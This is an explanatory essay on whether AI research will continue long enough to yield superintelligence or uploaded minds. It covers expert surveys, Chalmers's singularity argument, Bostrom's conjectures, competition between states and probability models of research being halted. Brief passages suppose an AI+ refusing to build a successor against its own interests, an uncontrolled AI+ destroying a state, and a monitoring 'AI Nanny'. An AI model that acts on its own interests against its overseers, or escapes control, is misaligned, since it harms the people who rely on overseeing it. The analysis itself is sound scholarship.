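# Will AI research continue long enough to produce superintelligence or uploaded minds, and what could halt it?

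## What is being asked, and the ways research could end

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive work. An uploaded mind would be a particular person's mind, copied from their brain and running on a computer. Neither exists yet. Researchers are working towards both, and many publications try to estimate when they will succeed. Many of the published dates assume that the research will continue, which readers easily miss.

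Researchers who survey experts about the future of AI tend to tell them to assume that research will continue. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and told them to suppose that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before they named any year. Sandberg and Bostrom had begun a similar question in 2011 with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reused the 2012 clause in a much larger survey. Their best-known result, a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task, is conditional on that clause, so quoting it alone misreports what the respondents forecast.

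The habit has lasted. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the forecasting methods for RAND, an American policy research organisation, and largely took for granted that investment and scaling would persist. They admit that this is uncertain and do not work out the alternative in detail. (Language models drafted most of that review and its human authors checked it, which is a reason to prefer the original studies where they overlap.)

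### Two different goals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans can do, and most authors treat it as a stage on the way to superintelligence. Their exact definitions differ, so a predicted date that is right under one can be badly wrong under another. Müller and Bostrom required a machine that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical human, which they called high-level machine intelligence. Grace and colleagues used the same name for a much stricter standard, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues require only that a system can do most economically valuable work. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set the standard at roughly the median human's level on most cognitive tasks, and they add that the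 first system to reach it will already be superhuman at many of them.

Definitions of superintelligence vary as well. Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Genewein and colleagues define it as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in a tenth of the time or less. They restrict the experts to the technology of 2010 so that the experts cannot win by building a superintelligence and using it. One route they describe from AGI to that level is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build still more capable ones. I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion" is the extreme form of this process.

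*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines a whole brain emulation as a computer model that matches a brain's internal causal workings at a chosen level of biological detail. A simulation only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs, by whatever means. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

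The online summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives minimum conditions for a model to be a candidate brain emulation. The model has to cover at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, follow an accurate connectome (a map of the neurons and the connections between them), distinguish types of cell, and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model could meet all of these conditions and still be inaccurate.

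An uploaded mind is a conscious whole brain emulation of a person. Zanichelli and colleagues leave consciousness and the preservation of personality out of their study, and philosophers dispute whether any emulation would be conscious. So neuroscientists could fully emulate a person's brain without settling whether they had uploaded a mind.

Superintelligence requires a capable system, whatever its internal structure, while uploading requires a faithful copy of a particular brain. A machine could outthink everyone alive without containing such a copy, and an excellent emulation of an ordinary person would be no cleverer than that person. Still, progress toward one goal might help with the other. Of Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 29% picked whole brain emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, including 46% of those at AGI conferences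 but none of the most-cited AI authors. A superintelligence might also do the neuroscience that uploading requires, though Genewein and colleagues caution that even progress far beyond human level would not guarantee this.

### Possibility, continuation and timing

Asking whether AI research will produce superintelligence or uploaded minds combines three questions: whether they are possible, whether research will last long enough to produce them, and, if so, when.

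The first two are easily confused in survey answers of "never". Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the probability of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and offered a "never" box for each. About 1% of respondents ticked it for the 10% mark, 4% for the 50% mark and 16.5% for the 90% mark. Since the question had already ruled out major disruption, these answers are most naturally read as doubt that anyone can build such a machine, or that one could ever be so sure of it. The averages leave them out, so the published dates come only from people who gave a date. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, whose results Müller and Bostrom reprint, 41% of 123 answers were that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. That question did not assume that research would escape disruption, so "never" could mean that the goal is impossible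 or that funding or civilisation would give out first, and nobody can now tell which was meant.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages in the arrival of a capability. It first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Later it goes into widely used products, and later still it measurably changes productivity, employment or security. In American factories, the productivity gains from electric power lagged its adoption by two to four decades. Research has succeeded once the capability exists, so a later halt could not prevent that, though it might still prevent wide use and measurable effects.

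### How AI research works, and what stopping it would involve

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than 100 experts, describes AI development in stages. Developers collect and clean an enormous amount of data. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a language model learns to predict that data over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Later training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or code. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. According to Genewein and colleagues, later training has begun over the past year to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more. Compute is the calculation that goes into training, testing or running AI systems.

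AI progress depends on more than compute. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been in the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researcher effort, the fall in the cost of computing, training data, funding, or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have reduced progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least, but they expected a substantial loss in every case. More respondents than expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misread the question.

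Some of these inputs multiply together. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, that spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold. The product is the growth of "effective compute", roughly tenfold a year, with wide uncertainty on every factor. If spending stopped growing but the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow by four or five times a year. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly too, since researchers find improvements by running experiments on the same chips. Research would slow seriously but would be far from ending.

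Few organisations can pay for work at the frontier, meaning the most capable models existing at a given time, but that does not make research easy to stop. Sarma and colleagues record that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model between 17 November and 11 December 2025, and that each briefly claimed the lead on some tests before the next one overtook it. If any one of the four had closed that autumn, progress at the frontier would have been delayed by perhaps a few weeks.

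Stopping research in one country would remove more of it, but Genewein and colleagues warn that development may move to places with weaker oversight, and that military and economic rivalry discourages any one side from holding back alone. A country that controlled an input the others could not replace would be an exception. The end of one method would not end the field either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that larger pretraining runs supplied most gains for years, but that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra compute at the time of use. If these sources also stopped producing gains, researchers would presumably look harder for something new.

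Halting the field, then, would mean stopping every capable developer, whatever their location or methods, and keeping others from taking their place. Existing systems would still be in circulation. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Smaller developers can also use distillation, which trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Abilities could therefore keep spreading for years after the best systems had stopped improving, though distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs a stronger model to copy.

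Brain emulation research is vulnerable in a different way, because the field is so small. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly, so it could end without a treaty if a few funders lost interest.

### Degrees of stopping, and their causes

In a slowdown, research continues at a lower rate. During the AI winters, for example, funding and interest fell sharply for several years at a time, but some researchers kept working. In a pause, research stops and later resumes, as it would if a law forbade large training runs for two years and then lapsed. In a permanent halt, research never resumes. This would happen if a catastrophe left no society able to make advanced chips ever again.

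If a goal is ten years away at the present rate, halving the rate makes it twenty years away, and a two-year pause makes it twelve. The pause would add somewhat less than two years if chips pile up in the meantime and allow rapid progress afterwards, which researchers call a compute overhang. Only a permanent halt would mean the goal is never reached, and people living through a long halt could not tell whether it was permanent.

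The possible causes fall into five groups. Present methods might reach technical limits and stop yielding more capable systems, however much anyone spends. Developers might run short of inputs such as chips, electricity or fresh data. Investors might withdraw their money, or lenders might tighten credit. A catastrophe such as a war, a pandemic or a disaster caused by AI might destroy the laboratories and supply chains or kill the people who run them. Governments or companies might deliberately restrict research, out of foresight or after an accident. Sarma and colleagues name most of these among the conditions for another AI winter. Genewein and colleagues discuss seven bottlenecks that cover similar ground, but do not claim to know which would only slow progress and which would stop it for years. Neither list includes a war or pandemic unrelated to AI, and the survey questions told respondents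 to ignore such events, so this literature gives the least attention to the causes most able to stop everything at once.

### Reading a forecast that contains an "if"

The 2047 forecast applies only if its stated assumption holds, so an unconditional forecast also needs an estimate of how likely that is. Suppose the respondents are right that an undisturbed world has a 50% chance of success by 2047, and that there is a one-in-five chance of something ending research for good before then. If any such end came at once, the overall chance of success by 2047 would be 40%. If it came only in the last few months, the chance would stay close to 50%, because most of the successes would already have happened. This calculation assumes that progress and interruption are unrelated, which is doubtful, since rapid progress may itself provoke the accidents or laws that end research.

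The clause is also vague about what counts as a disruption. A nuclear war would plainly disrupt "human scientific activity", but a treaty against large training runs arguably would not, nor would a collapse of investment in AI if physics and medicine went on as before. Some respondents may have allowed for a treaty or a collapse of investment in their dates, and others may not have.

Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This sounds like nearly the same event, but they left out the clause about disruption, and the 50% date came out at 2116, 69 years later than for the question that included it. The gap is poor evidence of how much delay researchers expect from disruption, because the two questions differed in other ways. Respondents had to think through particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, before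 they reached the question about all occupations, and some may have read it as asking about adoption and not feasibility. Grace and colleagues mention disruption as a conceivable explanation but say that they do not know the cause.

For dangers that persist over time, a hazard rate is more useful than a single probability. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. A constant 1% yearly hazard of a permanent halt gives a little under a 10% chance of a halt within ten years, about 40% within fifty years, and about 63% within a century. The century's total is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if research is still going. Real hazards would rise and fall, for example with international tension or the condition of the chip industry.

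The same steady hazard is therefore much more likely to end research before it reaches a distant goal than a near one. If AGI were ten years away and uploading fifty, a 1% annual hazard would give research about a 90% chance of lasting until AGI and about a 60% chance of lasting until uploading. But the two fields may face different hazards. A ban on large training runs would still let neuroscientists image brains, though it might slow their work if it also covered the AI tools that trace neurons through the images.

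## The philosophical argument that research succeeds unless something stops it

Respondents to the expert surveys had to assume that no major disruption to science would occur. Some philosophers have argued that research will produce superintelligence if nothing interferes. The argument goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Chalmers (2010) reformulated it with explicit premises in *The Singularity*.

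Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", and he expected it to be built by 2000.

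A machine that could design its successor would not necessarily do so, because it might not have that goal or might lack the materials. Good's reasoning also assumes that someone has already built an ultraintelligent machine.

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made a related argument about speed, which Eliezer Yudkowsky later shortened. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the newest hardware, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would then be complete after four years. Chalmers treats this speed explosion as logically separate from Good's intelligence explosion. He accepts that physical limits would keep both finite, but thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

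### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He qualifies each step with "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems.

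The time scales are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance before 2100 at over one-half. He distrusted forecasts based on the growth of computing power, because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms. His argument therefore doesn't depend on trends in chip speed continuing.

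Chalmers bases his case for the first premise mainly on brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts obey physical laws, and that researchers will eventually have the capacity to emulate it. An emulation that behaved roughly as a person does would count as AI, since he measures intelligence here by behaviour alone. Someone who doubts that the emulation would be conscious can therefore still accept the conclusion. An opponent could say that the brain is not wholly mechanical, or that nobody will ever manage to emulate it. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours neither objection, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

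Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, he gave this argument a secondary role, partly because of a point made by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Even if intelligence evolved on almost no planets, any creatures able to wonder about it would live on one where it did, so its evolution here is weak evidence that it is easy to produce.

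The second premise depends on how the first AI is made. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible, because beyond a certain point a better emulation is just a more exact copy of the same brain. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers expects emulation, if it came first, to help researchers find an extendible method, for example by running emulated brains on faster hardware.

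The third premise is Good's. Chalmers argues that the first AI+ can create a system that exceeds it by at least the margin by which it exceeds its own creator, and so on until AI++. This depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above the starting point.

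### Would the gains keep coming?

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that shrinking increases of this kind approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every increase to be at least δ. This answers the formal point but doesn't explain why anyone should expect increases of that size to continue, which Chalmers agrees is the key issue. He admits he has no knockdown argument and offers only suggestive evidence. Among humans, he says, fairly small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example is that Alan Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. He says the success of his case may depend largely on the proportionality thesis.

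A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks suggested a parallel to Good's argument. If people could train a superteacher, better at teaching than any existing teacher, it would train even better teachers, since training teachers is a kind of teaching, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This conclusion seems wrong, and Chalmers suggests some reasons. A teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any pupil can learn. AI designers can at least change the system that does the learning, but that is a fact about AI design that Good's argument does not include.

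If intelligence leveled off above the human level, speed could make up for part of the loss. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks something quite close to AI++ would still be possible.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at month 18. Thorstad argues that such a strong claim needs equally strong evidence, since rapid growth often slows down. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous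 model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. A United Nations projection he cites shows it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He adds that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, as happened in semiconductor research. The working paper, Thorstad (2022), called the growth assumptions "scientifically implausible", but the published version calls them "undersupported", which is weaker and easier to defend.

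Chalmers's 2012 reply came too early to answer Thorstad, but Chalmers could reasonably answer that he allows decades for each step after AI, so he needs far less growth than there is in Bostrom's model. Thorstad calculates that a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years. At 2% a year, the same growth would take almost 350 years, which is too slow for Chalmers. So exponential growth at a steady rate would suffice, as long as it was fast enough and lasted.

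Thorstad's point about ideas still counts against this more modest claim. AI systems could supply the extra researchers that harder problems require, but it is less clear that they could supply the extra chips and electricity as quickly. If he is right, superintelligence might arrive much later, and research would have to continue for longer to reach it.

### Which obstacles count as defeaters

Chalmers does not count every obstacle as a defeater. There would be a structural obstacle if humans were already near the upper limit of intelligence, if they could not create anything more intelligent than themselves, or if the gains diminished with each generation. There would be a correlation obstacle if the ability that kept growing did not bring other important abilities with it, for instance if systems became ever better at programming but no better at science or at making peace. Either kind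 of obstacle would make his argument wrong, even with the qualification "absent defeaters".

Chalmers classes defeaters as manifestation obstacles, meaning that the capacity to create AI or AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans) exists but nobody uses it. Some defeaters are motivational. People might lose the desire to create these systems, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. An AI+ might also decline to create a successor, either because it was designed that way or because it concluded that a successor would be against its interests. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a global war, and shortages of energy or money.

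Chalmers is inclined to think that manifestation obstacles are the most serious and that the most likely defeaters are motivational. He argues for this mostly by discounting the alternatives. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to the upper limit of intelligence, and that foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of AI+. He cannot exclude a war that ends technological progress, but does not estimate its probability. He thinks active prevention is entirely possible but doubts it would succeed indefinitely. He offers no model to support these judgements, and adds that it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters.

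### Does the qualification make the argument empty?

Chalmers's conclusion could turn out to be false because the definition of a defeater is narrow. If thousands of well-funded researchers tried to build superintelligence during three centuries of peace and failed, there would have been no defeater, and the conclusion would be false. It is therefore stronger than the claim "this will happen unless something prevents it", which is true of anything. It implies that superintelligence is physically possible and that human researchers are capable of building it.

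Resource shortages make this answer less secure. Suppose each further step in intelligence needed ten times as many chips as the one before. A critic could call this diminishing returns and conclude that Chalmers is wrong, but a defender could call it a shortage of chips, which his argument allows for. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry between circumstances that stop people from using a capacity and circumstances in which they never had it, but says this doesn't matter much for his purposes. It matters more to someone asking whether research will last, since a war or a ban might well come before anyone knows how to build superintelligence. His examples suggest that he would count these as defeaters, though strictly they would stop people from acquiring the capacity, not from using it.

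Loose time scales make the emulation premise hard to deny, but they also leave more time for something to halt research permanently. In 2012 Chalmers defended the premise by allowing until the end of this century to simulate individual cells very well, another century for the rest of the brain's structure, and one more for the body and its environment. On that schedule, research may have to last for nearly 300 years. If the chance of a permanent halt is a constant 1% per year, the chance of lasting that long is only about 5%. Temporary interruptions matter much less on this scale, because a twenty-year pause barely changes a forecast of "within centuries".

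The argument gives no basis for judging whether 1% is too high or too low. Chalmers says that considerations internal to AI cannot rule out disasters or active prevention, and that people would have to argue about their likelihood on other grounds.

### Bostrom's technological completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes a similar claim about technology in general. His technological completion conjecture holds that if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He compares research to sand poured into a large but finite box. Where people pour it determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box eventually fills. Progress elsewhere may eventually make a neglected technology so easy that even a tiny effort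 is enough to develop it.

The entry *Technological completion conjecture* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, overstates the conjecture by extending it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom limits it to important basic capabilities, gives no date, and points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that endless effort would never produce it. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent and effective ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second if there were no other way to obtain the same capabilities. Research in physics and medicine could continue under such a ban, so "efforts" would not have ceased, but superintelligence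 would never arrive.

The conjecture depends heavily on what "effectively cease" means. Human extinction would clearly count. A dark age of 500 years would not, on the most natural reading, because researchers could start again afterwards. A civilisation that keeps a few poor laboratories running forever but makes no progress is harder to classify. If "effectively cease" just means "fall below whatever level is needed to succeed", the conjecture comes close to being true by definition. Avoiding this would require setting the minimum level of effort in advance, which Bostrom does not do.

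Later in the same essay Bostrom considers a cycle in which civilisation collapses and recovers indefinitely. This would be a counterexample if research resumed in every cycle but never got far enough. He thinks it implausible, because the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill everyone. He also finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but could never recover from. All known collapses have been local, and other societies carried on.

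These reasons suggest that most setbacks would be temporary, but they give no reason to think extinction is unlikely. In 2002, Bostrom suggested that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%. He defines this as a disaster that destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits its future. Not all of that 25% counts against AI research succeeding, since a superintelligence might cause the disaster.

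### The simulation argument and Prinz's objection

Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument also allows for failure. He concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations at our level reach a "posthuman" stage, at which they could run enormous numbers of simulations of their ancestors; almost none that reach it choose to run many; or we are almost certainly living in a simulation.

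In the first of these cases, civilisations might die out, collapse, or stay near their present level of technology. The simulation argument does not establish how likely that case is. Even if that case were true, it would not follow that AI research usually fails, because a civilisation could build a superintelligence and be destroyed by it before reaching the posthuman stage.

Jesse Prinz, a philosopher who wrote one of the 26 commentaries, used the simulation argument against Chalmers. As Chalmers reports it, if a singularity is likely, then it has probably happened already, and we are probably simulated beings created by a superintelligence. Our creators would probably destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them, so catastrophe, one of Chalmers's defeaters, would be predictable.

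Chalmers has some sympathy for the simulation argument, but he doubts this last step. Superintelligent scientists would probably run millions of simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, much as people leave programs running overnight. They might also be able to prevent anything inside from escaping, and would then have little reason to interrupt the simulations. Both this view and Prinz's assumption that the scientists would be afraid of us are guesses about how such beings would behave.

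Prinz also suggested that people may destroy themselves by more ordinary means, such as disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers answers "perhaps so, perhaps not" and is content with a conclusion that holds if there are no defeaters.

### Competition as a reason why restraint might fail

If motivational defeaters are the most likely kind, much depends on whether people who decide to stop can keep to that decision. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, argues that they often cannot, because of a mechanism he calls military-economic adaptationism. Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains a military or economic advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe made this argument in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in reply to historians who reject technological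 determinism and say that technology only makes new choices possible.

Bertram, in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, makes a similar but probabilistic claim that a higher level of technological development increases the chance that a state or culture survives. This is easier to defend but predicts less. If the advantage is small, a state might go without the technology for a very long time, and even a few decades' delay could matter for AI.

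Dafoe's argument is about technologies that already exist and work. Nobody has superintelligence, so a government that refuses to develop it loses nothing to a rival yet. For the argument to apply to research, governments must expect the technology to be useful and fear that someone else will get it first. Chalmers encountered this fear when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. They generally agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI or AI+, because doing so would make it more likely that a foreign power created it first. This is a small piece of evidence, but it fits Dafoe's account.

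The technology must also benefit whoever adopts it. If a state built an AI+ that it could not control, the state might be destroyed along with its rivals. If that disaster also ended research before anyone reached AI++, competition would have produced one of Chalmers's situational defeaters. Governments that understood this would still feel pressure to compete, but they would also share an interest in stopping. They might not be able to trust one another to stop. An agreement that covered every capable state, however, would leave no outsider to gain the advantage that Dafoe describes.

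History also gives some reason for caution. *No True Scotland*, an essay on the paths technology can take, collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways. It argues from these cases that more paths were viable than people tend to assume, but acknowledges doubts about their relevance to the modern era. Those doubts seem reasonable, since an isolated society could once neglect an invention for centuries without meeting anyone who used it, whereas modern states watch each other closely.

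AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed using AI itself to enforce restraint. His "AI Nanny" would be an AI+ that monitored and prevented further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers replied that such a system would be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time it was ready. Enormous international coordination might avoid this problem, but a single rogue project could undo it. Since the nanny would itself be an AI+, it could only prevent steps beyond the first AI+.

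The argument from competition is weaker for uploading. More capable AI systems can be useful to armies and companies at many points on the way to superintelligence, but it is hard to see what advantage a state would gain from a half-finished brain emulation. Competition might still drive uploading research if governments or companies expected finished emulations to be valuable workers, or if brain research produced other useful technologies. Otherwise a state could neglect the field for a long time without falling behind its rivals.

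## Probability models of success and interruption

Neither Chalmers nor Bostrom estimates the chance that research will last long enough to succeed. In the simplest model for estimating it, success and a permanent halt can each happen in any year, at constant yearly rates *a* and *h* respectively. If neither happens, research starts the next year in exactly the same position. One of the two eventually happens, and the chance that success comes first is *a*/(*a*+*h*).

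With made-up rates of 5% a year for success and 1% for a halt, the chance that success comes first is 5/6, or about 83%. This chance depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so rates of 0.5% and 0.1% also give 83%, although the expected wait is ten times as long. If uploading had a success rate of 1% a year and the same 1% halt rate, its chance would be 50%.

The chance of success within *t* years is a/(a+h) × (1 − e^(−(a+h)t)), where e is about 2.718. With a at 5% and h at 1% per year, this gives 58% within twenty years, compared with 63% if a halt were impossible. The risk of a halt lowers the chance of success by five percentage points over twenty years but by 17 points in the long run, so a twenty-year forecast understates its eventual effect.

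The halt rate may rise as AI improves, because capable systems could provoke bans, sabotage or war. Suppose it stays at 1% a year for ten years and then jumps to 10%, while the success rate stays at 5%. Research has about a 38% chance of succeeding in the first ten years and about a 55% chance of still being under way when they end. If it is still under way, its chance of eventually succeeding is 5/15, or one third, which adds about 18 percentage points for a total of about 56%. If the jump came after thirty years, the total would be about 75%. Capable AI might also speed up research. If the success rate doubled to 10% when the halt rate jumped at year ten, the total would be about 65%.

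Unlike a permanent halt, a pause delays success but doesn't by itself prevent it. At a 5% annual success rate with no permanent halts, the expected wait is 20 years, or 25 years if research runs only 80% of the time. Pauses do leave more time for a permanent halt to occur. If the 1% annual halt rate also applies during pauses, the chance of eventual success falls from 83% to 80%. But if the pauses made research safer and so cut the halt rate to 0.5%, the chance would rise to about 89%, so a policy that delays superintelligence could make it more likely in the end.

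In the simple model, success is equally likely in every year. If the goal instead needed exactly 20 more years of work, a 1% annual halt rate would leave an 82% chance of success, almost the same as in the simple model. If it needed exactly 100 more years, the chance would be 37%, compared with 50% in the simple model.

### Estimating the success rate from past failures

Nobody knows the value of *a*. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimates it from very little information. He asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

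Davidson starts from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If each year is a trial and *n* trials have failed, the rule gives the next one a 1/(n+2) chance of success. Applied to the years from 1956 to 2020, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given the founders of the field a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

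His remedy is to choose a more sensible probability for the first trial, written 1/F. He also has to choose how quickly failures should lower the estimate. With his preferred setting, the chance of success on the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(F+n). The chance that the next *k* trials all fail is the product of their separate chances of failure, which simplifies to (n+F−1)/(n+k+F−1).

Davidson's central choice for F is 300. If the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 count as failures, the chance of no AGI in the next ten years is 369/379, so the chance of success is about 2.6%. Laplace's rule, which amounts to setting F at 2, gives about 12%. The 2.6% figure comes mostly from the starting assumption, because 70 failures have lowered the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370. Davidson concludes that the failure so far is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. To put the chance by 2036 much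 below 5%, someone would need to have expected, before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

He bases the 1/300 on four rough comparisons. One is a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields achieved, with a median time of 75 years. He reads it cautiously, because a list of successes leaves out the failures. Another is a set of notable mathematical conjectures, each of which had roughly a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year, though he doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. (Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a useful illustrated explanation by a research organisation, gives his first-trial probability as 4%. That is actually the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from 1/300.)

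A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the approach useless, saying there is no clear-cut first trial and no sensible probability to give it. Indeed, nobody in 1956 made one discrete attempt at AGI that either succeeded or failed. Davidson answers that the trials need not be real. The formula can be read as a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take, and he argues that the choice of inputs affects the results far more than treating effort as separate trials does. This answers the objection about the first trial, but the objection about its probability still has some force, since his own range for that probability spans a factor of ten.

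### Counting researchers or compute instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year when a few dozen do. Davidson therefore tries a second definition, in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He sets the first-trial probability so that this definition would give the same answer as the first if the field grew at 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014. But the number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so each year contains more trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

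The third definition counts each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run so far as a trial. This gives a probability of about 15%, because chips were getting cheaper while developers spent more on them. Part of the rise comes from giving some weight to a late starting date for the count, which excludes most of the early failures. Davidson used $100 million as a conservative figure for spending on the largest run by 2036 and $100 billion as an aggressive one. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build, so developers have probably passed the conservative figure about ten years early.

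The definition also determines how a halt affects the chance of success. If all research stopped for ten years, no trials would take place, so those years should not count as failures. When work resumed, the chance per trial would be the same as before. With F at 300 and 70 failures, twenty years of uninterrupted research give about a 5.1% chance of success. If a pause takes up ten of those years, the chance is 2.6%, but the ten lost trials can still take place later. After a permanent halt, there would be no more trials, and the total chance of success would stop rising.

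A partial restriction is harder to score. Suppose governments capped only the size of training runs. Research would have stopped completely if measured by compute, because nobody could exceed the previous record, but it would carry on as before if measured in researcher-years. The actual effect would presumably be somewhere in between, since work on algorithms would slow down but not stop.

Research can also slow almost to nothing without anyone stopping it. When the number of researchers levels off, each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until about 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI has still not arrived is 60% after 300 years of effort and 51% after 10,000 years. If the calculation counts calendar years instead of percentage increases in effort, the chances are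 50% and 3%. If progress depends on proportional growth in effort, as it might if good ideas keep getting harder to find, a field that stops growing could make almost as little progress as one that has shut down.

### Davidson's central figures and what they leave out

Davidson combines the three definitions, giving each an initial weight of 30% and giving 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then lowers the weight of any version under which AGI was likely by 2020. His central estimate of the chance of AGI is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, the chance by 2036 would fall to 4.6%, which is the more relevant number now.

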